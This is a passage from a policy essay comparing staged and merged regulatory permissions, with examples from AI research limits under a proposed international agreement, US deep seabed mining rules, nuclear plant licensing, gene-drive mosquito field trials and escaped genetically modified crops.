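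The MIRI thresholds have the same problem. If the computation needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now, and developers could then train it without permission. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because the thresholds would last much longer if nobody improved the methods.

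However, research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher reports that around half the innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. He lists 28 measures that might help governments check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automated reviews of companies' code, but some are not ready to use.

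Two things would make enforcement easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to find. Few people also have the necessary skills, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. This scarcity of skill will help less as AI systems do more of the research, because anyone who has such a system can copy it.

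Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. A reduction that large would delay progress considerably. But the MIRI agreement is meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, and even a small amount of secret research could defeat that aim.

### Research moving elsewhere

Scher and colleagues accept that research restricted in one country could continue elsewhere. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years. They therefore propose a worldwide agreement backed by export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

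A regulator loses more when a company moves its research abroad than when it moves only its sales. If only sales move, the regulator may still have the company's test results. If the laboratory moves too, the regulator may no longer be able to monitor the work or make it safer. A scheme like Salvador's reduces the risk that research will move because developers can still do it at home if they meet the conditions, although they may leave if the conditions are too expensive.

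### The loss of evidence

Refusing permission for research also means giving up evidence about safety. Salvador's scheme largely avoids this loss, because the training it authorises produces the model and the data that the regulator needs for its second decision. The MIRI agreement would limit the loss by letting researchers keep studying existing models and by letting the technical body exempt safety evaluations, even those that required training runs above 10^24 operations.

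It is less clear that this would be enough to end the halt. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. But they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in models so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers would therefore have to establish that their methods work before testing them on the models they were designed for.

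Training a dangerous model in order to test it could itself cause a catastrophe, and requiring separate permission to deploy the model does not solve this problem. The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn about stronger models by studying weaker ones. If they can learn enough, a regulator can authorise research in small steps and use the results of each to decide on the next. Otherwise, someone eventually has to permit the training of a dangerous model without good evidence that it is safe, and the deployment decision may come too late to correct the mistake.

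## The case for merging the two permissions

A second review is worth holding only if it could change the decision. When nobody had mapped the deep seabed or tested a nodule-collecting machine, regulators had good reason to wait for exploration results before deciding about mining. Supporters of merging the two permissions argue that this reason disappears once others have gathered the evidence. A second review then repeats the first, they say, and the company has to invest for years without knowing whether it will ever earn anything.

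### When one review is enough

In the earlier example, research stopped being worthwhile for anyone more than 95% sure that the technology was good. Supporters of merging believe that some industries have passed this point. The more harm a bad technology could do, the surer they need to be. If the harm is 2,000 instead of 200, the break-even point rises to 99.5%.

A separate argument concerns investment. Suppose a company must spend 60 on a project before the second decision and will earn 100 if the regulator approves it. The company will go ahead only if it thinks approval is at least 60% likely. If it cannot predict what the regulator will do, it may abandon a project that deserved approval. If it goes ahead and the regulator refuses, it loses the 60 that an earlier refusal would have saved.

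But the regulator can refuse a project earlier only if it can find the problem earlier. Some problems, such as a site with no escape route, are visible in the plans. Others appear only when someone explores the site or runs the machine. Merging the reviews saves money on problems visible in the plans, but it means the regulator approves the project before anyone knows about the others.

### The 1980 seabed act

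Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, while governments were still negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention. According to *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Congress expected the United States to join the treaty eventually. The United States never did, partly because of objections to the treaty's rules on seabed mining, so the act still governs American companies that want to mine in international waters.

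NOAA issued regulations for exploration licences in 1981 and for commercial recovery permits in 1989. A company had to hold an exploration licence, which lasts ten years, before it could apply for a recovery permit, which lasts twenty. Each application needed its own plan and environmental impact statement. NOAA has issued exploration licences under these rules but has never issued a recovery permit.

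The permit stage was always a weaker check than this sequence suggests. Under the act, a valid licence entitles its holder to a recovery permit if the holder is "otherwise eligible". NOAA explains that exploration earns no income, so Congress wanted to assure companies that the agency would not arbitrarily refuse them a permit after they had paid to explore. The agency concludes that it has no discretion to turn down an eligible licence holder.

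Eligibility includes an environmental test. NOAA must reject a proposed mining area if mining there would cause significant environmental harm that reasonable restrictions could not avoid. Exploration mattered mainly because it would supply the evidence for that test.

### The 2026 rule

In 1986, NOAA reserved a section of its draft regulations for a procedure combining the two permissions, to be written once the industry had matured. It filled in the section in January 2026, nine months after President Trump ordered the agency to speed up seabed permits.

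The combined application contains an exploration plan and a recovery plan. NOAA expects to usually prepare a single impact statement covering both, although it may prepare two or add a supplement later. It has declined to write guidelines on when it would do either. If NOAA approves the application, it can issue the licence and the permit together, and the company may start mining immediately. If the company qualifies only to explore, NOAA can issue the licence and withhold the permit.

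NOAA cites the mapping and equipment trials that others have already done. It adds that underwater robots and better sensors have made surveys faster, and that at least two companies are promoting prototype mining equipment. It also argues that its own regulations, not the act, required companies to apply in sequence, and that the act requires it to run review periods at the same time where practicable.

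The savings from avoiding duplicate work are modest. NOAA estimates that a company could start mining 100 days sooner, which would save it about $2.4 million in overheads. Preparing one application instead of two, and facing at most one hearing if NOAA proposes to refuse, would save about $70,000 more. But the combined application costs $350,000, compared with $200,000 for two separate ones, so a company would pay more under the merged procedure if it didn't save time. One commenter thought such small savings could not justify a faster route for an untested and risky industry.

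A hundred days is also short compared with a twenty-year permit. A company probably benefits more from certainty, because it can find out whether it may mine before it pays for any remaining exploration.

### The dispute over baseline data

NOAA received 24,441 comments on its proposal, and about 99% opposed either the rule or seabed mining in general. Most were copies or near copies, but opponents also wrote 1,477 of the 1,736 individual submissions. The most serious objection concerned baseline data, which describe the animals, water and sediment chemistry, and currents at a site before anyone mines it. Without a baseline, scientists may be unable to tell what the mining changed.

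Commenters argued that collecting these data is a primary purpose of exploration. They said that if NOAA writes its impact statement before exploration, it cannot properly analyse the effects of mining or compare alternatives that exploration might have suggested. Some disputed that the industry had matured, since no company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. Another commenter wanted NOAA to require a test-mining phase between exploration and full-scale mining.

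NOAA replied that applicants must still provide baseline data and that it can demand more if they provide too little. It expects to draw on the applicant's past exploration, recent work by others and its own earlier studies, including the Deep Ocean Mining Environmental Study and a general impact statement on seabed mining, both from around 1980. The agency said a compulsory test-mining phase was outside the scope of the rule.

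Merging the two permissions makes sense for a company that has already surveyed its site thoroughly, because a second application would add little evidence. But the rule does not limit the merged procedure to such companies. An applicant must show that it has the scientific, technical and financial resources to mine "in an expeditious and diligent manner". It can do so by describing past exploration, or by pointing to work by other companies, experience in other areas, agreements with experienced partners or new technology. NOAA removed wording from its proposal that could have implied that past exploration was required.

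NOAA justifies the merger by saying that much of the exploration has been done, but it doesn't make past exploration a condition of using the merged process. The remaining protection is that applicants must provide physical, chemical and biological information about the relevant area. How much this protects the seabed will depend on how much information NOAA demands from each applicant. When NOAA issued the rule, it was still updating its technical guidance on collecting such data.

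The company must complete its preliminary monitoring plan after the impact statement, but it can keep adding to its estimate of the deposit while it holds the licence or permit. The company bears part of the financial risk of an imprecise estimate, but an incomplete monitoring plan puts everyone else at risk, because the plan determines what damage anyone can detect, and people who comment on the draft impact statement may not see the final version.

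One commenter asked NOAA to make applicants state how uncertain their predictions were, for instance by giving a range for the pollution they expected to discharge. NOAA said it was not developing guidance on uncertainty. The lack of guidance matters more in a merged review than in a sequential one, because the agency has to decide whether to allow mining based on the evidence available at the start.

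### The Metals Company's application

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that applies through an American subsidiary, was the first company to use the merged procedure. It wants to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where the International Seabed Authority also claims jurisdiction.

In April 2025 the company applied for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres, and that July it applied for two exploration licences (applications A and B). According to NOAA, it replaced application A with a combined application after the new rule took effect. Marine Technology News reported that the combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres for both exploration and mining. The company is therefore now seeking to mine more than two and a half times the area it first requested.

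On 28 April 2026 NOAA found that the combined application contained the required information. WorkBoat, a trade publication, noted that this was not approval. The public could then comment until 19 October, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* (2026).

The company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That decision may be certification, an intermediate step in which NOAA confirms that the applicant and its plans meet the legal requirements. NOAA then has up to 180 days to publish a draft impact statement and proposed terms for the licence and permit, according to the Environmental Law Institute, and it can extend that period. Certification in December would therefore not allow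 the company to start mining.

Application B is still for exploration only. In August, NOAA announced that it would study the environmental effects of granting the company a ten-year exploration licence (Stevenson, 2026, *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining*). On 30 September, two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application, apparently this one. One of the groups, the Center for Biological Diversity, alleges in a press release that NOAA withheld all the relevant materials from the public, including studies of the effects and information about whether the company qualified (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

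The lawsuit doesn't challenge the merged procedure, but its complaint would matter more under that procedure. In a sequential process, people who could not see the evidence about exploration might still get to examine the evidence about mining when the company applied for its second permission. A merged process may offer them only one set of hearings and comments covering both exploration and mining.

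### The leases near American Samoa

Mining in American waters comes under a different law, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act. On 19 November 2026 the government auctioned two 20-year leases near American Samoa, the first leases for deep-sea minerals in the United States since a brief venture off California more than 60 years ago. A startup called Wetstone U.S. Ventures won both for the minimum bid of $3 million each (Wieffering, 2026, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*). The leases cover more than 31.5 million acres (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale*), so the company bid about 19 cents an acre.

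These leases keep the two decisions separate. Wetstone can survey the seabed and prepare plans for testing or mining, but it may mine only if the project passes further environmental reviews. Meanwhile, no other company can mine there. A government can therefore protect an explorer from rivals without approving the mine in advance. But the company still faces the risk of a later refusal, which a merged permit is meant to reduce.

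Three days before the auction, a court ordered the National Marine Fisheries Service to assess the danger to endangered species more thoroughly, calling the agency's earlier review "cramped, expedited, informal". Wieffering says it is unclear whether the leases will survive the legal challenges.

### Shoreham

Nuclear power provides the best-known example of a company that invested heavily and then could not use what it had built. An American utility traditionally needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. It could start building with a preliminary design, and the regulator reviewed the final design during construction.

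The Long Island Lighting Company received its construction permit for the Shoreham plant, on the north shore of Long Island, in 1973. In the 1960s it had expected the plant to cost about $70 million, but the final cost was more than $5 billion.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plans for protecting people within about ten miles of every nuclear plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, decided it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in any emergency plan. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

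The company finished the plant anyway, and in 1985 the NRC let it run tests at up to 5% of full power. The NRC granted a full operating licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant. The state bought Shoreham, which had never run commercially, for one dollar and dismantled it. Electricity customers paid for much of the loss through higher bills.

Supporters of merging cite Shoreham as evidence that the regulator should settle the hard questions before construction. Long Island's geography was well known in 1973, and a serious review of evacuation then might have saved billions of dollars.

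However, the Shoreham case also supports a separate second decision. The accident that made evacuation a national concern happened six years after construction was approved, and the county could act on what people had learned because the plant still needed permission to operate. Shoreham also shows that refusal is sometimes still possible after heavy spending, although the refusal came from the county and the state. The federal regulator, which controlled the formal second decision, granted the licence.

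### The combined nuclear licence

In the same month that it licensed Shoreham, the NRC adopted rules for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. Opponents argued in court that the law required two separate steps. An appeals court upheld the rules in 1992, and Congress wrote the combined licence into law that year.

The utility now submits its final design, site studies and emergency plans before construction. It can use a site or a standard reactor design that the NRC has already approved. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the utility must carry out during construction, and the criteria for passing each one. Before the utility can load fuel and operate the reactor, the NRC must find that the plant meets all the criteria. Opponents can get a hearing at this stage only if they present evidence that the plant has not met a criterion, or will not meet it, and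 that this would make the plant unsafe to run.

This keeps a second review but narrows it. The NRC checks whether the utility has built the plant it promised, and normally does not reconsider whether that plant was a good idea. The regulator announces its standard in advance, as Henry and Ottaviani recommend when tests are cheap.

A combined licence would have only partly helped Shoreham. Planning for emergencies before construction would have exposed the county's objections sooner, if the county had already held them. But the NRC introduced the ten-mile zones in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so a licence issued in 1973 could not have included them. The NRC can also impose new safety requirements on licensed plants, so a combined licence does not give a utility complete certainty.

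The combined licence has not ended stranded investment either. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of half-built reactors after spending about $9 billion, although they already had combined licences. Two similar reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. In both projects, construction problems did far more damage than any late decision by the regulator.

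The combined licence works as regulation because engineers can specify much of what a safe plant must do before anyone builds it. They can say how much water a pump must deliver and then measure whether it does. Ecologists could not write an equally complete specification for a patch of seabed whose species nobody has sampled. A single licence for AI, such as the one Smith sketches, would have a similar problem. A regulator can specify the security of a data centre in advance, but it may not know which of the finished model's abilities to test.

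### Safeguards after a merged seabed permit

NOAA keeps considerable powers after it issues a licence and permit together. The licence and the permit each have their own environmental conditions, which NOAA can change later if necessary to protect the environment. The company must monitor the effects of its work and submit annual reports. NOAA can prepare a supplementary impact statement if new information suggests significant effects it has not evaluated. It can also suspend work immediately to prevent significant environmental harm, and the president can order a suspension on grounds set out in the act. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime.

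These powers leave it to the government to intervene. In the old sequence, a company could not mine until NOAA had considered its recovery permit application with the exploration results available. Under a merged permit, mining may continue unless someone finds a reason to stop it. A poor baseline makes harm harder to prove, so the agency may find its powers hardest to use where it granted the permit with the least information.

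A suspension also comes too late to prevent some of the damage. It can stop a sediment plume from growing, but it cannot put back the nodules, which take millions of years to form and provide a hard surface for many deep-sea animals. The act also requires a permit holder to pursue its mining plan diligently to keep the permit. NOAA could therefore end up pressing a company to make progress while scientists are still collecting the data they need to judge the effects.

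NOAA could correct much of this through the conditions of each permit. It could require a company to complete a baseline survey and a small mining test, and forbid full-scale mining until the agency had found in writing that the results met criteria set in advance. The 2026 rule does not require such a condition but does not appear to prevent one. The company would still file a single application and would know the standard before it invested, and NOAA could refuse full-scale mining without waiting for harm to occur.

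## Can a field test be kept from becoming a release? Gene drives

Unlike a small mining test, which ends when the company switches off its machine, a field test of a gene drive may have no end. The modified animals breed, and a self-sustaining drive becomes more common with each generation and may spread beyond the test site.

Mosquitoes that carry malaria are the leading candidates for a gene drive. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that malaria killed 445,000 people in 2016, about 90% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. A suppression drive would reduce the number of mosquitoes, for instance by making females sterile. A replacement drive would leave the mosquitoes alive but less able to transmit the parasite. Because the mosquitoes would spread the drive themselves, either type could protect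 people in places that clinics and bed nets reach poorly, but a trial is hard to contain for the same reason.

### How a homing drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and passes one of them to each of its offspring. A homing drive, the best-studied type, is a stretch of DNA that encodes a cutting enzyme and a guide molecule, which leads the enzyme to a particular site. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, it works in three steps:

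1. The enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at the site where the drive is missing.
2. The cell repairs the cut, using the chromosome with the drive as a template.
3. The repair copies the drive across, so both chromosomes now have it and nearly all the offspring inherit it.

Let q be the share of chromosomes in the population that carry the drive, and c the probability that the copying succeeds. Suppose that mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm. A share q² of them have two copies of the drive and always pass it on. A share 2q(1 − q) have one copy. They would pass an ordinary gene to half their offspring, but they pass the drive to (1 + c)/2 of them. The drive's frequency in the next generation, q′, is therefore:

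q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + c)/2 = q[1 + c(1 − q)]

If c is 0.9 and the drive starts at 1%, it passes 99% in ten generations. An ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms the mosquito has a c of zero, so in a large population it stays near 1%.

| Generation | Homing drive | Ordinary neutral gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1% |
| 4 | 12% | 1% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 80% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.2% | 1% |

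Malaria mosquitoes can produce roughly a generation a month in warm, wet conditions, so the ten generations the drive needs to spread from 1% to over 99% would take about a year. A smaller release that starts the drive at 0.01% would add only eight generations.

### Resistance, fitness costs and isolation

The formula leaves out three things that could slow a drive or stop it.

The first is resistance. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which can alter the site so that the guide no longer matches it. If this happens every time copying fails, and c is 0.9, one in ten of the original chromosomes becomes resistant and the drive levels off at about 90%. If the drive also harms its carriers, resistant mosquitoes leave more offspring and resistance may eventually replace the drive, but only after the drive has swept through the population.

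Designers can make resistance rarer by targeting a DNA sequence that the mosquito cannot alter without losing something it needs. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues at Imperial College London targeted *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally. Their drive spread through two caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and both died out.

A fitness cost means that carriers leave fewer offspring. While the drive is rare, almost every carrier has one copy, and the drive's frequency is multiplied each generation by about (1 + c)(1 − s), where s is the share of offspring that a carrier loses. The drive spreads as long as this factor is greater than one. With a c of 0.9, it can spread even if carriers lose 47% of their offspring. A much weaker drive, with a c of 0.2, can still spread if they lose nearly 17%.

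Isolating a test site reduces how often the drive reaches other places, but not what it does once it gets there. If each mosquito that leaves the site has a 5% chance of starting a new spread, the chance that at least one of a hundred will do so is over 99%. A site that loses a few insects a year may therefore be isolated enough to test an ordinary modified mosquito but not a self-sustaining drive.

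Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) combined these factors in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*. CRISPR is the gene-editing tool that provides the cutting enzyme and guide. Noble and colleagues took copying and resistance rates from laboratory experiments and simulated small releases, such as 15 modified animals in a population of 500. Even the least effective drives reported by then were likely to invade the local population, and then other populations connected to it by very low rates of migration. Other researchers had suggested that resistance would keep such drives from getting far. In the simulations, resistance prevented the drives from taking over large populations completely but did not reliably stop them from spreading.

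They concluded that a supposedly contained field trial could spread a drive to places where nobody had agreed to it, and that self-sustaining drives are suitable only when people want to change the species everywhere, as in preventing malaria. One of them, Kevin Esvelt, had helped propose CRISPR gene drives four years earlier.

The model covers only drives that alter a population, whereas a suppression drive might wipe out the local mosquitoes before any carriers leave. It also treats each population as well mixed, although real mosquitoes live in scattered villages and die back in the dry season. These limits make the speed of spread uncertain, but they are weaker reasons to expect a trial to stay where the researchers put it.

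### The phased pathway

The National Academies set out a five-phase path in 2016. The last column of the table shows how far researchers could still withdraw a self-sustaining drive.

| Phase | Work | Can researchers still withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Choose a site, plan containment and set thresholds for success | Nothing exists to withdraw |
| 1. Laboratory | Test stability, survival and breeding in cages | Yes, if the cages hold |
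| 2. Field research | Test in large outdoor cages, on islands or in other restricted settings | Only if the isolation holds |
| 3. Staged release | Carry out a series of releases into the open environment | Probably not |
| 4. Surveillance | Monitor the effects after full release | Probably not |

In phase 0, researchers write a profile of the organism they hope to produce. In the committee's hypothetical example, the drive must reach more than 95% of the target species and reduce the population by more than 60% within a year of release. Interbreeding with related species must stay below 1% over ten generations. A project that misses its thresholds may go back a phase.

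The phase 2 precautions suit an organism that people can find and kill. Researchers would mark the test animals so staff could recognise them, ask neighbours to report sightings, and use traps or insecticide if some escaped or the trial had to stop. The committee also wanted field tests to wait until researchers had studied ways to counter an escaped drive. One was a reversal drive, a second drive that would undo the first, but reversal drives were still theoretical in 2016.

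In 2021, Taxiarchi and colleagues stopped a suppression drive from destroying caged mosquito populations by adding mosquitoes that produce a protein blocking the drive's cutting enzyme. But in the wild, these mosquitoes would have to catch up with the drive, and using them would mean releasing a second modified organism that nobody had tested outdoors.

Islands are the committee's preferred natural barrier, but organisms and viruses have escaped from island trials. In the best-known case, in 1995, Australian scientists were testing a lethal rabbit virus in pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off South Australia. By October the virus had reached the mainland, probably on flying insects, and it spread across much of the country. The government approved it for pest control the following year.

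Some mosquitoes travel much further than a few kilometres. In 2019, Huestis and colleagues reported catching malaria mosquitoes in nets 40 to 290 metres above villages in Mali, and estimated that the wind could carry them up to 300 kilometres in a night. A drive may also spread to other species. James and colleagues note that *Anopheles gambiae*, the main target in Africa, belongs to a group of eight closely related species, some of which interbreed.

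The measurements create a further difficulty. To learn whether a drive reduces malaria, researchers need to compare villages that have it with similar villages that do not. A self-sustaining drive will eventually reach the second group, so the comparison works only for a limited time. Trial designers have considered several ways around this:

- They could first measure only how the drive spreads, which requires no comparison villages because no wild mosquito had the drive beforehand, and then study malaria in a separate trial far away.
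- They could assign villages at random from the start and leave wide buffer zones between the two groups.
- They could treat the villages as a sequence, in which each one serves as a comparison until the drive arrives.

The first design means releasing the drive in two distant regions before anyone knows whether it prevents malaria. The second makes the trial area much larger, and under the third, the drive will spread throughout the area.

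The World Health Organization wrote in the 2021 edition of its guidance on modified mosquitoes that field tests of such drives are better seen as a "continuum of expanding releases". The boundary between phases 2 and 3 then depends mostly on how far the drive has spread. James and colleagues had already compared drive mosquitoes to biological control agents, such as insects that farmers import to attack a pest, which people can rarely recall. Regulators judge those agents mainly before the first release, and the group wanted them to do the same for drives, making the major decision at the end of laboratory testing.

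That moves the deployment decision to an earlier stage, when the evidence comes from cages and computer models. Cages can provide quite a lot of it. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues reported that the *doublesex* drive eliminated mosquito populations within a year in large indoor cages that imitated dusk and other natural conditions. But no cage contains the predators, rival species and seasons that will determine the drive's ecological effects.

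### Drives meant to stay local

Researchers have designed other drives that would make a trial easier to contain. A threshold-dependent drive spreads only if it is common enough to begin with. In the simplest design, mosquitoes with two copies of the modified gene or none are healthy, but those with one copy leave fewer offspring. The rarer version of the gene is more likely to end up in a one-copy mosquito, because most potential mates carry the other version. The rarer version therefore declines, which puts the threshold at 50%.

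A few escapees will normally be far below that threshold. Suppose that mosquitoes with one copy lose half their offspring, and that 1% of the breeding mosquitoes in a neighbouring area arrive each generation from an area where every mosquito is modified. The modified gene then settles at around 2% in the neighbouring area. If arrivals exceed about 7%, the gene passes the threshold and spreads through the population. Local containment thus depends on the arrival rate, which researchers can measure before the trial, with some margin for error.

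People could also reverse such a drive by releasing enough wild mosquitoes to push it back below the threshold. But to exceed 50%, researchers have to release at least as many modified mosquitoes as already live in the area, and do so again in every new area. This is feasible for a town or an island but probably not for most of rural Africa.

A daisy-chain drive eventually stops spreading instead. Noble, Esvelt and their colleagues split the drive into several elements on different parts of the genome. In a chain of three, element C makes B copy itself, and B does the same to A, which carries the useful trait. Nothing copies C, so it passes to only half the offspring, like an ordinary gene. It becomes rarer as carriers breed with wild mosquitoes, or if it harms its carriers. Without C, B stops spreading, and later A does too.

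For the last link of the chain, suppose that only 2% of mosquitoes carry B once the elements have mixed at random. A then copies itself in only 2% of the mosquitoes where it otherwise could, so its average copying rate is 0.018 instead of 0.9. Under the recursion, A rises from 1% to about 1.2% in ten generations.

A daisy-chain drive could become self-sustaining if two of its elements share similar DNA sequences, because a rare rearrangement could join them into an element that copies itself. The designers identified guide sequences different enough from one another to make this less likely. A regulator would still want to know how often it happens in very large populations, since a single mosquito carrying the joined element might be enough to spread it.

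Both types could give staged licensing a real field trial that a regulator can end, which it otherwise lacks. Researchers could put a trait into a local drive, observe its ecological effects in one district, and seek permission for a self-sustaining version only if the results were good. The trial would not show how resistance develops over hundreds of generations or what happens when an entire species changes, so the final decision would still go beyond the evidence, though by less than it would without a trial.

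### Does a small trial differ from a large release?

Developers complain that critics confuse small trials with large deployment. A trial might release a few thousand mosquitoes near one village, with monitoring and a plan for stopping, whereas a malaria programme would cover countries. Regulators accept this distinction between trial and deployment for drugs. In the developers' view, a campaign against field trials stops people from collecting the evidence that critics say is missing.

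Whether the developers are right depends on the type of mosquito. Sterile males leave no descendants, so a trial of them ends within weeks of the last release. A modified gene with no drive can persist, but normally stays rare unless it helps its carrier. For a threshold-dependent drive, the size of the release determines the outcome, so the distinction between small and large releases matters as much as the developers say. For a self-sustaining drive, size mainly affects timing, and releasing a hundred mosquitoes may lead to the same result as releasing ten thousand, only several months later.

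Some critics treat every modified mosquito as though it carried a self-sustaining drive. A rule that covered all modified mosquitoes would block trials that researchers can end. It would be better to base the first permission on how the organism spreads than on how many the applicant plans to release.

A national regulator can authorise a trial only on its own territory, but mosquitoes cross borders. If a drive spread from a trial in Burkina Faso to any of its six neighbours, people there would live with a deployment that their own government had never considered.

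### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, has followed the step-by-step approach. Its plan starts with sterile males, moves to males whose offspring are mostly male, and ends with mosquitoes that carry a gene drive. In July 2019 it released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa.

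On 11 August 2025 it released the second type in another village, Souroukoudingan. These males were fertile, and their modification gave them fewer daughters, but it contained no gene drive and would have disappeared over several generations. The national biosafety agency had approved the work. Eleven days later the government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its activities in the country. Officials had already sealed the buildings that held the insects and said they would destroy the remaining samples. Civil society groups had campaigned against the project, and the consortium replied that it had complied with national law throughout.

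The halt shows that a government can abruptly withdraw a research permission, even after its regulator has approved a trial. It was effective because the modification in these mosquitoes would die out without further releases. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, the same order would have closed the laboratory and ended the monitoring while the drive kept spreading.

Other teams are still working on drives. In December 2025, researchers from the Ifakara Health Institute in Tanzania and Imperial College reported in *Nature* that mosquitoes they had engineered in Tanzania hindered malaria parasites taken from local patients. The anti-malarial genes can copy themselves only if the mosquito also inherits the cutting enzyme, which comes from a separate strain, so a mosquito that escaped with only one part could not start a drive. Keeping the parts separate is a stronger safeguard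 than physical containment, but it lasts only until researchers want to test the complete drive outdoors.

### The Convention on Biological Diversity

The nearest thing to an international rule comes from the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined. In 2018 its members agreed that governments should consider introducing gene-drive organisms into the environment only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Governments should also seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities where appropriate. The same conditions apply to experimental releases, so a field trial counts as a release, but each government decides whether the conditions have been met.

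At their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity welcomed guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with engineered gene drives. The guidance is voluntary, as Target Malaria noted in its account of the meeting. The *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, called the guidance balanced because it covers potential benefits, including to human health, as well as risks. Critics got less than they wanted. An expert group had recommended deeper assessments of some applications of synthetic biology, the broader field that includes gene drives. According to Third World Network, a campaign group that favours precaution, negotiators dropped the proposal after strong opposition.

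The same disagreement continued in 2026. In August, the Convention's scientific advisers sent governments a draft decision with many passages in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed. One bracketed paragraph in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) would have governments take a precautionary approach to "research and development, innovation, environmental releases and use". That wording covers both laboratory work and commercial use, with no approval step between them. Elsewhere the draft offered a choice between creating a new expert group and declaring that none was needed. None of its operative paragraphs proposed a moratorium. A year earlier, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature had rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress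 votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*.

Governments considered the draft at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) records that they adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms. The Convention still has no body that could grant or refuse permission for a gene-drive trial, so a country that the mosquitoes might reach cannot veto their release by another country.

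### Two crops that left their trial fields

Ordinary genetically modified crops have no gene drive and do not fly, so they should be much easier to contain. The United States has allowed thousands of field trials of these crops, most with no known escape. Two of the known escapes show how containment fails and what regulators can do afterwards.

LibertyLink 601 was a long-grain rice that tolerated the weedkiller glufosinate. Aventis tested it in small plots between 1998 and 2001, including at a university research station in Louisiana, then dropped it without seeking permission to sell it. Bayer bought the business in 2002. In August 2006 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced that traces of LibertyLink 601 had turned up in the commercial rice supply. It had also got into the seed stock of a popular variety called Cheniere, so farmers had been planting it without knowing.

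Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and the European Union demanded tests on every shipment. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to farmers in five states. The USDA investigated for over a year but could not establish whether pollen or a seed mix-up was responsible, and it took no enforcement action. In November 2006, during the investigation, the agency approved the rice for unrestricted cultivation, reasoning that the rice closely resembled two types already judged safe. Bayer had applied for approval after the contamination came to light and said it had no plans to sell the rice.

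The contamination appears not to have harmed anyone's health. But the second gate had become a formality, because refusing approval could not have removed the rice from the supply. The escape also became public only five years after the last trial. In that time, a gene drive like the one in the earlier example could pass through about 60 generations of mosquitoes.

Creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass, escaped more visibly. Scotts and Monsanto had modified it to survive glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller, and in 2002 Scotts planted about 400 acres of it in central Oregon. It is harder to contain than rice because it is perennial, has light pollen and tiny seeds, and can breed with wild relatives. Researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency, led by Lidia Watrud, placed unmodified plants around the area and tested the seeds they produced. Most of the gene's spread was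 within 2 kilometres, but it reached some of the test plants 21 kilometres away and wild plants 14 kilometres away. In 2003 a windstorm also scattered seed beyond the fields.

Scotts took the fields out of production and tried to remove the stray plants. Three years later, Zapiola and colleagues tested 585 bentgrass plants growing wild in the area, and 62% of them survived the weedkiller glyphosate. The resistance gene was not a gene drive, but it gave the plants an advantage wherever people sprayed glyphosate. In 2010 people found more of the grass along irrigation canals near the border between Oregon and Idaho, where it had spread from other seed fields.

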